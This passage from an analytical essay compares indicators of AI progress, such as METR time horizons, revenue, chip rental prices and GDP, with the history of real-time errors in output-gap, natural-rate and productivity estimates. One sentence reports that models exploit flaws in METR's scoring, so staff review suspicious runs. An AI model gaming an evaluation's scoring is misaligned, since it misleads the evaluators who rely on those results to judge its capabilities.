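METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it used. The last column below converts the width of each interval into months of progress, using the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023.

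| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Width of the interval in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | 12 |

The low end of the range for Opus 4.6 is the central estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Both models faced largely the same tasks, so the ranking of Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.5 is more certain than either estimate. The size of the improvement, which an analyst needs to detect acceleration, is far less certain.

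METR also revises old estimates. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software (METR, 2026). The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, for mostly the same models, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. Recent progress thus looked markedly faster after the tasks changed, without any new model, although the 131-day estimate lay within the old margin of error.

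The way METR times people matters less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

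Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rose almost steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, the horizon was under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the frontier crossed the easier range between those two models. Some of the rapid growth in horizons over that period may come from measuring difficulty in human time rather than from faster progress in AI.

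METR takes at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, and some important models go without an estimate for months. Models can also exploit flaws in the scoring, so METR's staff review suspicious runs before publishing a result.

### Capabilities that are getting harder to measure

METR released a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI R&D were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

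*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised how the field measures AI, welcomed the broader tests and said much more work was needed.

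The latest horizon is about one working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information. If they are right, the frontier in November was already near 40 hours, a level Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of the year. That comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

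Measuring AI performance on longer tasks takes much more human work. To have two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator needs 3,200 hours of specialist work before testing any models. Computers can't mark tasks that need judgement, so experts have to read the results. The experts may disagree, and it can take months to find out whether a research idea was any good.

The tasks that are hardest to score could also hold back automated research. If Chan and colleagues are right that one remaining human task, such as choosing research directions, can limit the whole process, an analyst most needs to know how good AI is at these tasks.

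### Revenue and the price of compute

Todd's favourite "benchmark" is revenue, because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI probably find it more useful, and the money buys more chips for the next round of research. Companies can still inflate revenue by offering discounts, or by multiplying one good month by 12 and reporting the result as an annual figure. Revenue also lags capability, since customers need time to find uses for a new model.

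The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this growth could last, because there was not enough compute to serve so many customers.

The growth rate of total revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies with revenues of 90 and 10 grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company becomes a larger part of it. Analysts should therefore look at each company's growth separately. That should become easier now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, since listed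 companies have to publish regular accounts.

The price of renting AI chips could give earlier warning, because buyers bid according to what they expect to earn. Todd argues that if AI systems could do office work and chips were scarce, the price of compute would rise towards the value of that work. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost around $2 an hour in spring 2026, and Todd estimated that a single H100 could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. An American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so the rental price could have risen a great deal.

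Chip rental prices had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but in the four months before Todd wrote, they rose by 30%. On the old trend they would have fallen by 11%, so they were 46% above it. Todd could not tell whether this was the start of a lasting rise or a burst of demand for new coding tools. A shortage of chips or electricity would also raise prices. One advantage of prices over every index in this section is that nobody revises them afterwards.

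### Productivity and GDP

National statistics cover the whole economy and come from agencies with little reason to favour any AI company, but they are slow. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends. It revises that estimate over the next two months, and each September it revises several years of data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes output per hour about a week after the first GDP estimate and later revises it too. A surge in January would therefore first appear in quarterly figures in late April or early May, combined with everything else that affected the economy.

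The publication delay is small compared with the time AI takes to affect output at all. Davidson's forecast of a ten-year impact takeoff illustrates this longer lag. Growth in the AI industry is also hard to detect in GDP because the industry is a small part of the economy. Sales of $100 billion a year are about a third of one per cent of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. If those sales tripled in a year, they would add at most 0.7% to GDP, and less in practice, because GDP excludes what the industry buys from other firms.

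AI can also raise GDP before it becomes more capable. A new data centre counts as investment during construction, although imported chips are subtracted from the total. A jump in output might therefore reflect what investors expect from AI rather than what it can do. Similarly, output per hour can rise because firms have bought more equipment or less productive businesses have closed.

### Lead time against reliability

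The table below lists the indicators roughly in the order that a speed-up in AI research would affect them. Reliability means how much a sudden rise in an indicator should change an analyst's mind about the growth regime. Both columns are judgements.

| Indicator | When a speed-up would show | Reliability | Most likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time and AI's share of the work | Months before the models that result | Moderate with consistent internal records; low for published shares of code | People still limit the pace at one crucial step |
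| Capital share and distribution of compute | Months before the models that result | Low alone; moderate alongside time records | Dearer chips or one large training run |
| Scores of unreleased models | Weeks or months before release | Fairly high for insiders; low for outsiders | A company catches up with its rivals |
| Price of compute | Possibly before release, if buyers expect gains | Low | A shortage of chips or electricity |
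| ECI | Days or weeks after release | Moderate over several releases; low for one | New benchmarks, or a shorter wait before release |
| Time horizon | Weeks or months after release | Moderate for the doubling time; low for the horizon of a top model | A few long tasks, or a new task suite |
| Revenue | A quarter or more after release | Moderate for the usefulness of AI; low for the pace of research | A fast-growing company gains market share |
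| Productivity and GDP | Probably years after release | Low for this purpose, despite careful measurement | An investment boom or the business cycle |

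## How wrong real-time estimates of the output gap and natural rates have been

Nobody yet knows how accurate the first readings of AI indicators will prove, because the main indicators are only a year or two old. Economists have a much longer record of estimating the output gap, which is output minus potential output, the level above which inflation tends to rise. Central banks infer potential output from the trend in output, and their real-time estimates of the gap have often proved badly wrong.

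### Eight ways to draw a trend

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, worked out what an economist would have concluded about the US output gap in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, using only the output figures available at the time. They wrote the logarithm of output as the sum of a trend and a cycle:

q = μ + z

Here q is log output, μ is the trend and z is the output gap. Only q is observable, so any estimate of the gap depends on a method for drawing the trend. They tried eight:

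- Three methods fit a fixed shape to the data: a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a line with a bend at the end of 1973, when growth slowed. They brought in the bend only from 1977, since economists could not reasonably have recognised it much sooner.
- The Hodrick–Prescott filter draws a smooth curve that bends gradually to follow the data.
- The Watson and Harvey–Clark models treat the trend and the cycle as separate random processes and estimate both. Watson assumes that long-run growth is constant, while Harvey–Clark lets it drift.
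- The Kuttner model adds inflation data to Watson, and the Gerlach–Smets model adds them to Harvey–Clark. Both use a Phillips curve, an equation that links changes in inflation to the output gap.

For each quarter, Orphanides and van Norden applied a method to the output data available at the time and kept only the estimate for the latest quarter in the data. These estimates form the real-time series. To get the final series, they applied the same method once to the data as they stood in early 2000. The typical revision in the table below is the root mean square, meaning the square root of the average squared revision.

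| Method | Standard deviation of the final gap (% of output) | Typical revision (points) | Autocorrelation of revisions from one quarter to the next | Quarters in which the real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 0.91 | 49% |
| Quadratic | 2.72 | 2.91 | 0.96 | 35% |
| Line with a bend | 2.58 | 1.78 | 0.85 | 22% |
| Hodrick–Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.93 | 41% |
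| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Kuttner | 3.63 | 3.97 | 0.92 | 49% |
| Harvey–Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.92 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets | 1.95 | 2.17 | 0.80 | 41% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the standard deviation of the output gap. Five of them got the sign wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The errors also persisted, with autocorrelations ranging from 0.80 to 0.96. If errors fade at the rate these imply, half of an error remains after nine months at the low end and after more than four years at the high end.

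Some of the worst errors came at turning points. The straight-line method's real-time estimate for the bottom of the 1975 recession showed an extreme slump, but its final estimate for that date is roughly zero. Around business-cycle peaks, every method underestimated the gap on average, all but one by more than 1.5 points. An economist relying on these methods would have underestimated the danger of inflation when it was highest. The different methods' estimates mostly rose and fell together, but their levels differed widely.

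Even with its large staff, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did no better than these simple formulas. Orphanides and van Norden cite revisions to the staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s with a root mean square of 2.84 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.44 for the gap itself. The official estimates that the Fed relied on in the 1960s and 1970s, which came from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, were even worse.

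All these figures understate the true error if revisions improve the estimates, because the final series contains errors of its own.

### Why better data would not have helped much

A revision can come from corrected data, from re-estimated parameters, or from seeing what happened next. Orphanides and van Norden separated these by moving from the real-time estimate to the final one in steps. For the Watson model, the average revision was 2.53 points, and it breaks down like this:

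| Step | What changes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time to "quasi-real" | Final data replace the original vintage, but the sample still stops at the same quarter | 0.37 |
| "Quasi-real" to "quasi-final" | Parameters estimated from the whole period replace those estimated from data up to that quarter | 1.45 |
| "Quasi-final" to final | Later quarters help to place the trend in the earlier one | 0.71 |

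Data corrections account for about a seventh of Watson's average revision. For the four methods without estimated random processes (the three fixed shapes and the Hodrick–Prescott filter), the typical revision would have been only 10 to 15% smaller if statisticians had published perfect output figures from the start. Gerlach–Smets is an exception, since changing the data vintage alone moved its estimates by about 2 points, but its parameters were also unusually unstable.

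The rest is the end-of-sample problem, which is that a trend is hardest to estimate at its latest point. Suppose output has grown by 3% a year for a decade and then grows by 1%. If potential output is still growing by 3%, the economy is now 2% below potential. If potential growth has also dropped to 1%, the gap is zero. The figures published so far fit both accounts equally well, however accurate they are. Growth of 5% the next year would suggest a temporary slump, and another year of 1% would suggest a lasting slowdown. Economists can estimate the trend in the middle of a series using data from before and after that point, but decisions have to be made at the end of the series, where the later data don't exist yet.

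Watson's large parameter effect has the same origin. The model uses one constant rate of long-run growth, but US growth slowed over the period, so each slow year lowered the estimate of that rate. This also lowered the estimates of potential output for all earlier years, so output that had looked depressed in real time later looked normal.

Adding inflation data raised the typical revision from 2.78 points for Watson to 3.97 for Kuttner, and from 1.82 for Harvey–Clark to 2.17 for Gerlach–Smets, even though inflation is supposed to reveal whether output is above potential. Relative to the size of the gap, Kuttner did slightly better than Watson, while Gerlach–Smets did worse than Harvey–Clark. Using inflation adds parameters, eight for Kuttner and six for Gerlach–Smets, and short samples don't estimate them precisely. If we treat the parameters as known, the average standard error is 1.93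 points for Gerlach–Smets and 2.32 for Harvey–Clark. Allowing for uncertainty about the parameters raises these to 8.78 and 2.46.

### Natural rates of unemployment and interest

Central banks also use two other latent variables. One is the natural rate of unemployment, at which inflation holds steady. The other is the natural rate of interest, or r-star, which is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which output settles at its potential and inflation stays stable.

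In *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997) estimated this rate from US data for 1955 to 1994. A typical estimate for 1990 was 6.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 7.7%. Actual unemployment that year was about 5.6%, which was within the interval, so unemployment could have been either too low or too high for stable inflation. Models that let the natural rate change over time gave intervals at least as wide.

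The natural rate is the unemployment rate at which inflation tends neither to rise nor to fall. Inflation rose after eight of the 13 years when unemployment was between 5 and 6%, and after three of the six years when it was between 6 and 7%. Over the whole range, lower unemployment went with rising inflation, and the relationship is statistically clear. But the points scatter so widely around the line that nobody can say precisely at what unemployment rate it crosses zero, and that rate is the natural rate.

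The natural rate of interest is even less certain. *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Laubach and Williams, 2001) estimates a rate that averaged about 3%, with an average standard error of about 1 to 2.5 points, depending on the assumptions. The main version has a standard error of 2 points, which makes a 95% interval nearly 8 points wide. The paper also compares estimates based on data up to each date with estimates based on the whole period. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, slightly more than the variation in the natural rate itself, and only about 10% of any error disappeared each quarter. This comparison understates the error in real-time estimates because both sets of estimates use model parameters estimated from the full period.

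A poor estimate could still be better than none. In simulations, a central bank that used the real-time estimate did 34% worse on a combined measure of instability than one that knew the true natural rate. A bank that assumed a constant natural rate of 3% did 53% worse. But the simulated bank had the right model of the economy and knew potential output exactly, advantages that no real central bank has.

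Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, measured how much those advantages matter. They took six methods of estimating each natural rate and compared each method's real-time estimates with its own later ones, which shows how large the misperceptions are if the economist has chosen the right method. They also paired every real-time series with every later series, making 36 combinations, to allow for the economist choosing the wrong method.

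| | Natural rate of unemployment | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of misperceptions, right method (range over six methods) | 0.52 to 0.78 points | 0.90 to 1.70 points |
| Standard deviation, method uncertain (median of 36) | 0.75 points | 1.96 points |
| Standard deviation, method uncertain (largest of 36) | 1.34 points | 3.24 points |
| Autocorrelation, method uncertain (median of 36) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

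At an autocorrelation of 0.98, half of an error is still there more than eight years later.

Comparing forecasts gives economists little help in choosing the right method. Orphanides and Williams found that the standard errors of inflation forecasts one quarter ahead ranged only from 1.10 to 1.14 points across the methods. Estimates made with hindsight also disagree. Estimates of the natural unemployment rate for 1980, made about twenty years later, ranged from 6.2 to 9.8%. Actual unemployment was 7.2%, so economists still could not agree on whether it had been above or below the natural rate.

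### Misperceptions and the inflation of the 1970s

Orphanides and Williams argue that errors like these could have contributed to the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s. The median of the later estimates of the natural rate of unemployment rises from 5.0% in 1970 to 7.3% in 1980. Officials who did not know the natural rate had risen would have taken high unemployment as a sign of a weak economy, kept interest rates low, and caused inflation.

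The size of the effect can be worked out from the Taylor rule, a well-known formula for setting interest rates. In the form that Orphanides and Williams give, the rule is

f = r̂ + π + 0.5(π − π\*) − 1.0(u − û)

where f is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation, π\* is the inflation target, u is unemployment, and r̂ and û are the bank's estimates of the two natural rates. Suppose the bank has r̂ right but û is two points too low. The rule then sets the interest rate two points too low. Inflation rises until the inflation term makes up for the mistake. When the economy settles, unemployment is at its true natural rate and the interest rate after inflation is at its own, which leaves

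π − π\* = 2(u\* − û)

where u\* is the true natural rate of unemployment. A two-point mistake therefore leaves inflation four points above target for as long as the mistake lasts. A stricter version of the rule, with twice the response to unemployment, stabilises the economy better when the estimates are right. With the same two-point mistake, it leaves inflation eight points above target. Orphanides and Williams call it a paradox that a policy which would be best with known natural rates can do so badly when they are rising unnoticed.

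Other economists explain the inflation of the 1970s differently. Oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1979. President Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep money easy before the 1972 election. Many officials also believed that unions and large companies drove inflation and that monetary policy could do little about it. A more direct challenge to blaming poor estimates is that the Fed raised interest rates by less than inflation rose, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms. That would have been a mistake even with perfect estimates of the output gap.

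The last explanation is hard to tell apart from misperception, because a central bank that believes output is far below potential will also keep rates low while inflation rises. The only way to separate them is to compare interest rates with the estimates officials had at the time. A decision that was reasonable then can look like neglect when judged by revised figures. Orphanides and Williams support their account with a simulated economy, which can show that misperceptions were large enough to matter but not that they were the main cause. They see the 1990s as the reverse case. The natural rate of unemployment drifted down, and if the Fed had trusted real-time estimates, it might have tightened policy so much that prices fell. Instead, the Fed acted more cautiously, and the boom continued with low inflation.

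### Whether the Fed's estimates improved

There is some evidence that institutions can get better at estimating the output gap in real time. Edge and Rudd (2016), in *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, found that the Fed staff's estimates became much more reliable after the mid-1990s. In an earlier version of the paper, they also ran six purely statistical methods over both periods, and five showed no such improvement. They concluded that a calmer economy was probably not the whole explanation. Pooling several methods and applying judgement to the results seemed to help the staff. The staff's errors still tended to last, with an autocorrelation of 0.91, partly because they were slow to recognise faster productivity growth in the 1990s.

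When Quast and Wolters (2023) repeated the test in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap* with the same real-time figures but a later vintage as the final estimates, the improvement shrank.

| Period | Vintage treated as final | Typical revision | Standard deviation of the gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | November 1994 | 2.79 | 2.47 | 1.13 |
| 1994–2006 | October 2008 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.53 |
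| 1980–1992 | December 2016 | 2.88 | 2.38 | 1.21 |
| 1994–2006 | December 2016 | 1.32 | 1.44 | 0.92 |

With the 2016 vintage, revisions for the later period were again nearly as large as the gap. The staff's estimates had still improved in one way, since they no longer had the bias of the 1980s, when the staff underestimated the gap by more than two points on average.

Most of the change came from a single revision in March 2012, when the staff lowered their estimates of potential output and revised their estimates of the gap back to the 1990s. The other two large revisions that Quast and Wolters identify, in August 2002 and December 2010, also followed recessions. Standard statistical methods, apart from those that assume a fixed trend, showed no comparable shifts, so the staff had evidently changed their minds about how the economy worked. A shock had led them to reinterpret periods that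 had seemed settled for a decade or more.

The Fed keeps these estimates confidential for about five years, so outsiders could not have learned of the 2012 revision until 2017, a year after the published study reported the improvement.

Quast and Wolters also found a ratio of only 0.57 for 2007 to 2014. This may be a real advance, but their final vintage came just two years after that period ended, and the estimates for 1994 to 2006 had looked equally good at the same age. Researchers have to wait for revisions before they can judge a real-time method, and they can never be sure that no more will come.

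### What honest error bands can do

*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that economists should treat a real-time estimate as a forecast. A weather forecast of 10 to 20 degrees has not failed if the temperature turns out to be 18. Likewise, a gap estimate of −1% with a well-calibrated interval from −5 to +3% is still a good estimate if the final figure is +2%. Some criticism of the estimates may therefore be misdirected, since the mistake is to publish or use the −1% without its interval.

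The interval is hard to get right. When the same paper tested its approach on the euro area in simulated real time, the measures of uncertainty could be unreliable too. Orphanides and van Norden found mixed results for the United States. Revisions were about as large as the models' standard errors implied, or smaller, for Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets, but far larger for Watson and Kuttner. Kuttner's standard errors implied revisions of about 1.3 points, and the actual revisions were about 4 points.

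The intervals that passed the test were also too wide to be much use. For both Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets, the 95% band around the gap included zero in virtually every quarter for 32 years, even with hindsight. Bands that reflect the true uncertainty make revisions unsurprising. They would have given officials in the 1970s reason not to act as if they knew the gap, but officials could not have used them to decide whether to raise or lower interest rates.

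### The natural rate of interest in 2025 and 2026

Better methods and two more decades of data have not solved the problem. John Williams, who co-wrote both studies of natural rates from the early 2000s and now runs the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in a speech that unobservable variables still have important implications for monetary policy (summarised in the bank's *Key Takeaways from President Williams's Remarks on the Economic Stars*, 2025).

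In Liberty Street Economics' *Comparing Apples to Apples* (2025), he and Sophia Cho reconstructed the real-time estimates that later versions of his model would have produced since the mid-1990s. The estimate rose by 1.75 points during the productivity boom of the late 1990s, then fell by the same amount. It fell by another 1.5 points after the 2008 financial crisis, to about 0.5%, and stayed there for most of the 2010s.

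Output swung so sharply during the pandemic that the New York Fed stopped publishing estimates for more than two years and had to modify the model before resuming. The reconstructed series shows r-star rising to a little above 1% and then falling back to about 0.75%, only a quarter of a point higher in 2024 than in 2019. At least on this model, anyone who thought the rise would last would have been wrong. A forecast of a fall also failed. The financial news service MNI reported that Williams put r-star at about 0.5% for early 2023 and that his model, using private economic forecasts, projected that it would fall slightly below zero.

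Different methods still give very different estimates of r-star. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) collected six estimates for the last quarter of 2025, ranging from just under 1% to just over 3%. Under the Taylor rule, a two-point difference in r-star changes the recommended interest rate by the same amount. The six estimates averaged 1.43%, and the Fed's median estimate has tended to follow such averages with a lag. The highest estimate came from bond prices, but an August 2025 post on Liberty Street Economics found that market-based measures did not improve predictions of future real interest rates beyond what the models already provided.

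Investors seem to be just as uncertain. A model in Liberty Street Economics' *A Window into Bond Investors' Uncertainty About R-Star* (2026) puts a 95% band of plus or minus 1.7 points around their real-time estimates. Using the whole history from the 1960s to 2022 narrows the band by less than a quarter, to plus or minus 1.3 points.

### Reading any trend at its last point

None of these studies is about AI, so their results apply to it only by analogy. But the end-of-sample problem isn't specific to economies, because it comes from the arithmetic of trends. If a new model scores well above the old trend line on a capability index, the score fits both a one-off jump and a steeper slope. Cleaner benchmarks would reduce the measurement error, but we would still need scores from later models to tell the two apart.

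A run of similar readings is also weaker confirmation than it seems. If 90% of each quarter's error carries over to the next, averaging four quarterly readings reduces the typical error by only about 6%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Nobody has measured how persistent the errors in AI indices are, but a flawed benchmark or a wrong assumption about difficulty affects every model scored with it, so some persistence is likely. Four updates of one index that all show acceleration are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be.

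A confidence interval from a single method leaves out the chance that the method is wrong. For the natural rate of interest, allowing for that chance raised the median misperception well above what most single methods implied. Comparing several indices built on different assumptions gives a fairer idea of the uncertainty. Making one index more elaborate may give a worse one, as adding inflation data did for the output gap, and the risk is greater in a field with only a few years of results for estimating the extra parameters.

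Analysts can at least keep their original estimates so that they can later measure their own errors. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* page publishes real-time estimates of r-star separately from current ones, so anyone can see what the model showed at the time. If an AI index overwrites its old scores whenever it adds a benchmark, its users can't make that comparison. The largest revisions are also likely to follow a major surprise, as they did at the Fed after recessions, and a real change in the growth regime would be such a surprise.

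An output gap usually stays within a few per cent of zero, so errors of two or three points can obscure it indefinitely, but AI capability on a self-feeding path would keep moving away from its old trend. In the earlier example with β = 0.3, the distance from that trend grew from about one ECI point after the first year to seven after the second. The acceleration would eventually become obvious unless saturated benchmarks made the errors grow as fast. Real-time errors would still delay its recognition, and a fast takeoff would leave decision-makers little time to respond.

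## How long it took to recognise changes in productivity growth

A change in productivity growth can last for decades, so it is a closer parallel to a change of growth regime in AI than an output gap, which closes after a few years. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 3% a year until the early 1970s, about 1.5% a year from 1973 to the mid-1990s, and nearly 3% a year for roughly the next decade. Both changes are easy to see on a chart today, but officials and forecasters took four to six years to accept each of them.

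### The slowdown of 1973

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of trend productivity growth that the Council of Economic Advisers published in the 1970s. The Council put the trend at 2.8% in early 1970, 2.4% in early 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The 1974 cut can hardly have been a response to the slowdown, which had barely begun. The first real response therefore came in 1977, more than three years after the slowdown began, and the full response in 1979, after more than five. Academic economists reached a consensus only in the late 1970s.

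Productivity growth usually drops in a recession and rebounds afterwards. The US economy fell into a deep recession just as the trend changed, so economists had good reason to expect the weak figures to be temporary.

Statistical tests would not have detected the 1973 bend much sooner. Orphanides and van Norden chose 1977 as the earliest reasonable date for adding it, and the tests they used to check that choice supported a similar date.

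### The speed-up of the 1990s

Economists now date the speed-up to about 1995. The table shows the long-run productivity growth that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), mostly private economists, expected at the start of each year. It also shows productivity growth in the year just ended, as statisticians first reported it and as they reported it in 2004. All figures come from Edge and colleagues.

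| Start of | Previous year's growth, first report | The same year's growth, 2004 data | CBO | CEA | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1996 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1997 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
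| 2002 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Four years into the speed-up, the Council had raised its estimate by a tenth of a point. The private forecasters had at first lowered theirs, because the official data for 1996 showed productivity growing by only 0.7%. Statisticians later raised that figure to 2.5%.

The jump in early 2000 followed a large revision of the national accounts in late 1999, which also changed how statisticians measured output. Forecasters in the survey attributed about 0.2 points of their increase to that revision. Even then, many economists had doubts. In September 1999, Plosser (1999) described belief in a lasting revival as strong "in some corners". The doubts faded in 2001, when productivity kept growing through a recession. In a speech that June, Fed governor Laurence Meyer said the United States did have a "new economy", if the term meant a sharp acceleration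 in productivity tied to information technology (Federal Reserve, 2001).

### A learning rule that behaves like the forecasters

Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces most of this history. It treats each year's growth as a trend plus noise, and it lets the trend drift a little every year. A forecaster who sees only the total updates like this:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest growth − old estimate)

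This is a Kalman filter with a constant gain. The gain, K, is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as a change in the trend. The best value depends on φ, the variance of the yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

K = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

Edge and colleagues mainly used a gain of 0.115, which they took from earlier research. This gain is best if the typical yearly change in the trend is about an eighth the size of the noise.

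Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1.5% and growth is 3.5%. The surprise is 2 points, so the estimate rises by 0.23 points to 1.73%. If growth is 1% the next year, the surprise is −0.73 points and the estimate falls to 1.65%. With a gain of 0.22, the estimate would rise to 1.94% and then fall to 1.73%.

Suppose the true trend jumps from 1.5% to 3% and growth is exactly 3% every year from then on. The table shows the forecaster's estimate of the trend under each of the three gains Edge and colleagues tried. The last column shows how far the estimate would move after one fluke year with growth 2 percentage points above it.

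| Gain | After 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | Effect of one fluke year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.16 points |
| 0.115 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.23 points |
| 0.22 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 0.44 points |

With the middle gain, the forecaster needs six years to recognise half of the change, even though this example has no noise. The high gain halves the wait but makes the forecaster react more to temporary fluctuations. These are common, and the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as the changes in trend. Nobody knows the right gain, either. For one of the studies that Edge and colleagues cite, the 90% confidence interval for the gain includes zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never changes.

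When run on the data that economists had at the start of each year, the rule closely matched the private forecasters from 1996 to 2004. The cumulative change in its estimate since 1995 differed from the change in their average by 0.12 percentage points in a typical year, and never by more than 0.3. Its estimate also fell in 1997 and 2002, when theirs did. The match is more impressive because the rule's gain was taken from other research rather than fitted to the survey. The rule does less well for the 1970s. By early 1974 the Council had cut its estimate by 0.4 points while the rule's had risen slightly, although by 1980 both had fallen by similar amounts.

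Edge and colleagues emphasise the role of bad data. With revised data, the rule's estimate no longer falls to 1% in 1997, but it still rises only from 1.7% in 1995 to 1.8% in 1999 and 1.9% in 2000. Better statistics would have kept forecasters from wrongly lowering their estimates, but would not have helped them recognise the speed-up much sooner.

More frequent data would not have helped much either. The annual gain of 0.115 comes from a quarterly estimate of 0.03, and four quarterly updates add up to about the same as one annual update. The same arithmetic should apply to AI, although none of this research concerns it. Updating a capability index every month would reveal a change sooner only if the extra scores contained new information about the trend.

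### Models with two growth regimes

A constant gain suits a trend that drifts, but productivity trends seem to stay the same for decades and then shift. *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity* (French, 2001) found that changes in the trend were rare and included very large ones in 1973. (Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labour and capital together.) For such a series, it makes more sense to ask which of a few regimes the economy is in.

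*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) uses a model with two regimes, in which productivity grows by either 2.9% or 1.3% a year. The model gives the probability of each regime, and new data shift that probability according to how much better they fit one than the other.

A simplified calculation shows why this takes time. Suppose an economist initially gives the high-growth regime a 10% chance, and the noise in annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, equal to the difference between the regimes' average growth rates. A year of 2.9% growth is 1.65 times as likely under high growth as under low growth, so the probability rises to only 15%. Reaching 90% would take nearly nine such years. If the noise were half as large, it would take a little over two.

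Kahn and Rich reduce the noise by adding data on hourly pay and consumption per hour worked. Both should rise in line with productivity over the long run, and each has its own short-term ups and downs. Their model also uses hours worked to separate out the business cycle. In a conference version of the work, *Tracking the new economy*, they reported that productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of a change of regime. But adding share prices, which ought to respond quickly to better prospects, made the estimates more erratic, even with hindsight.

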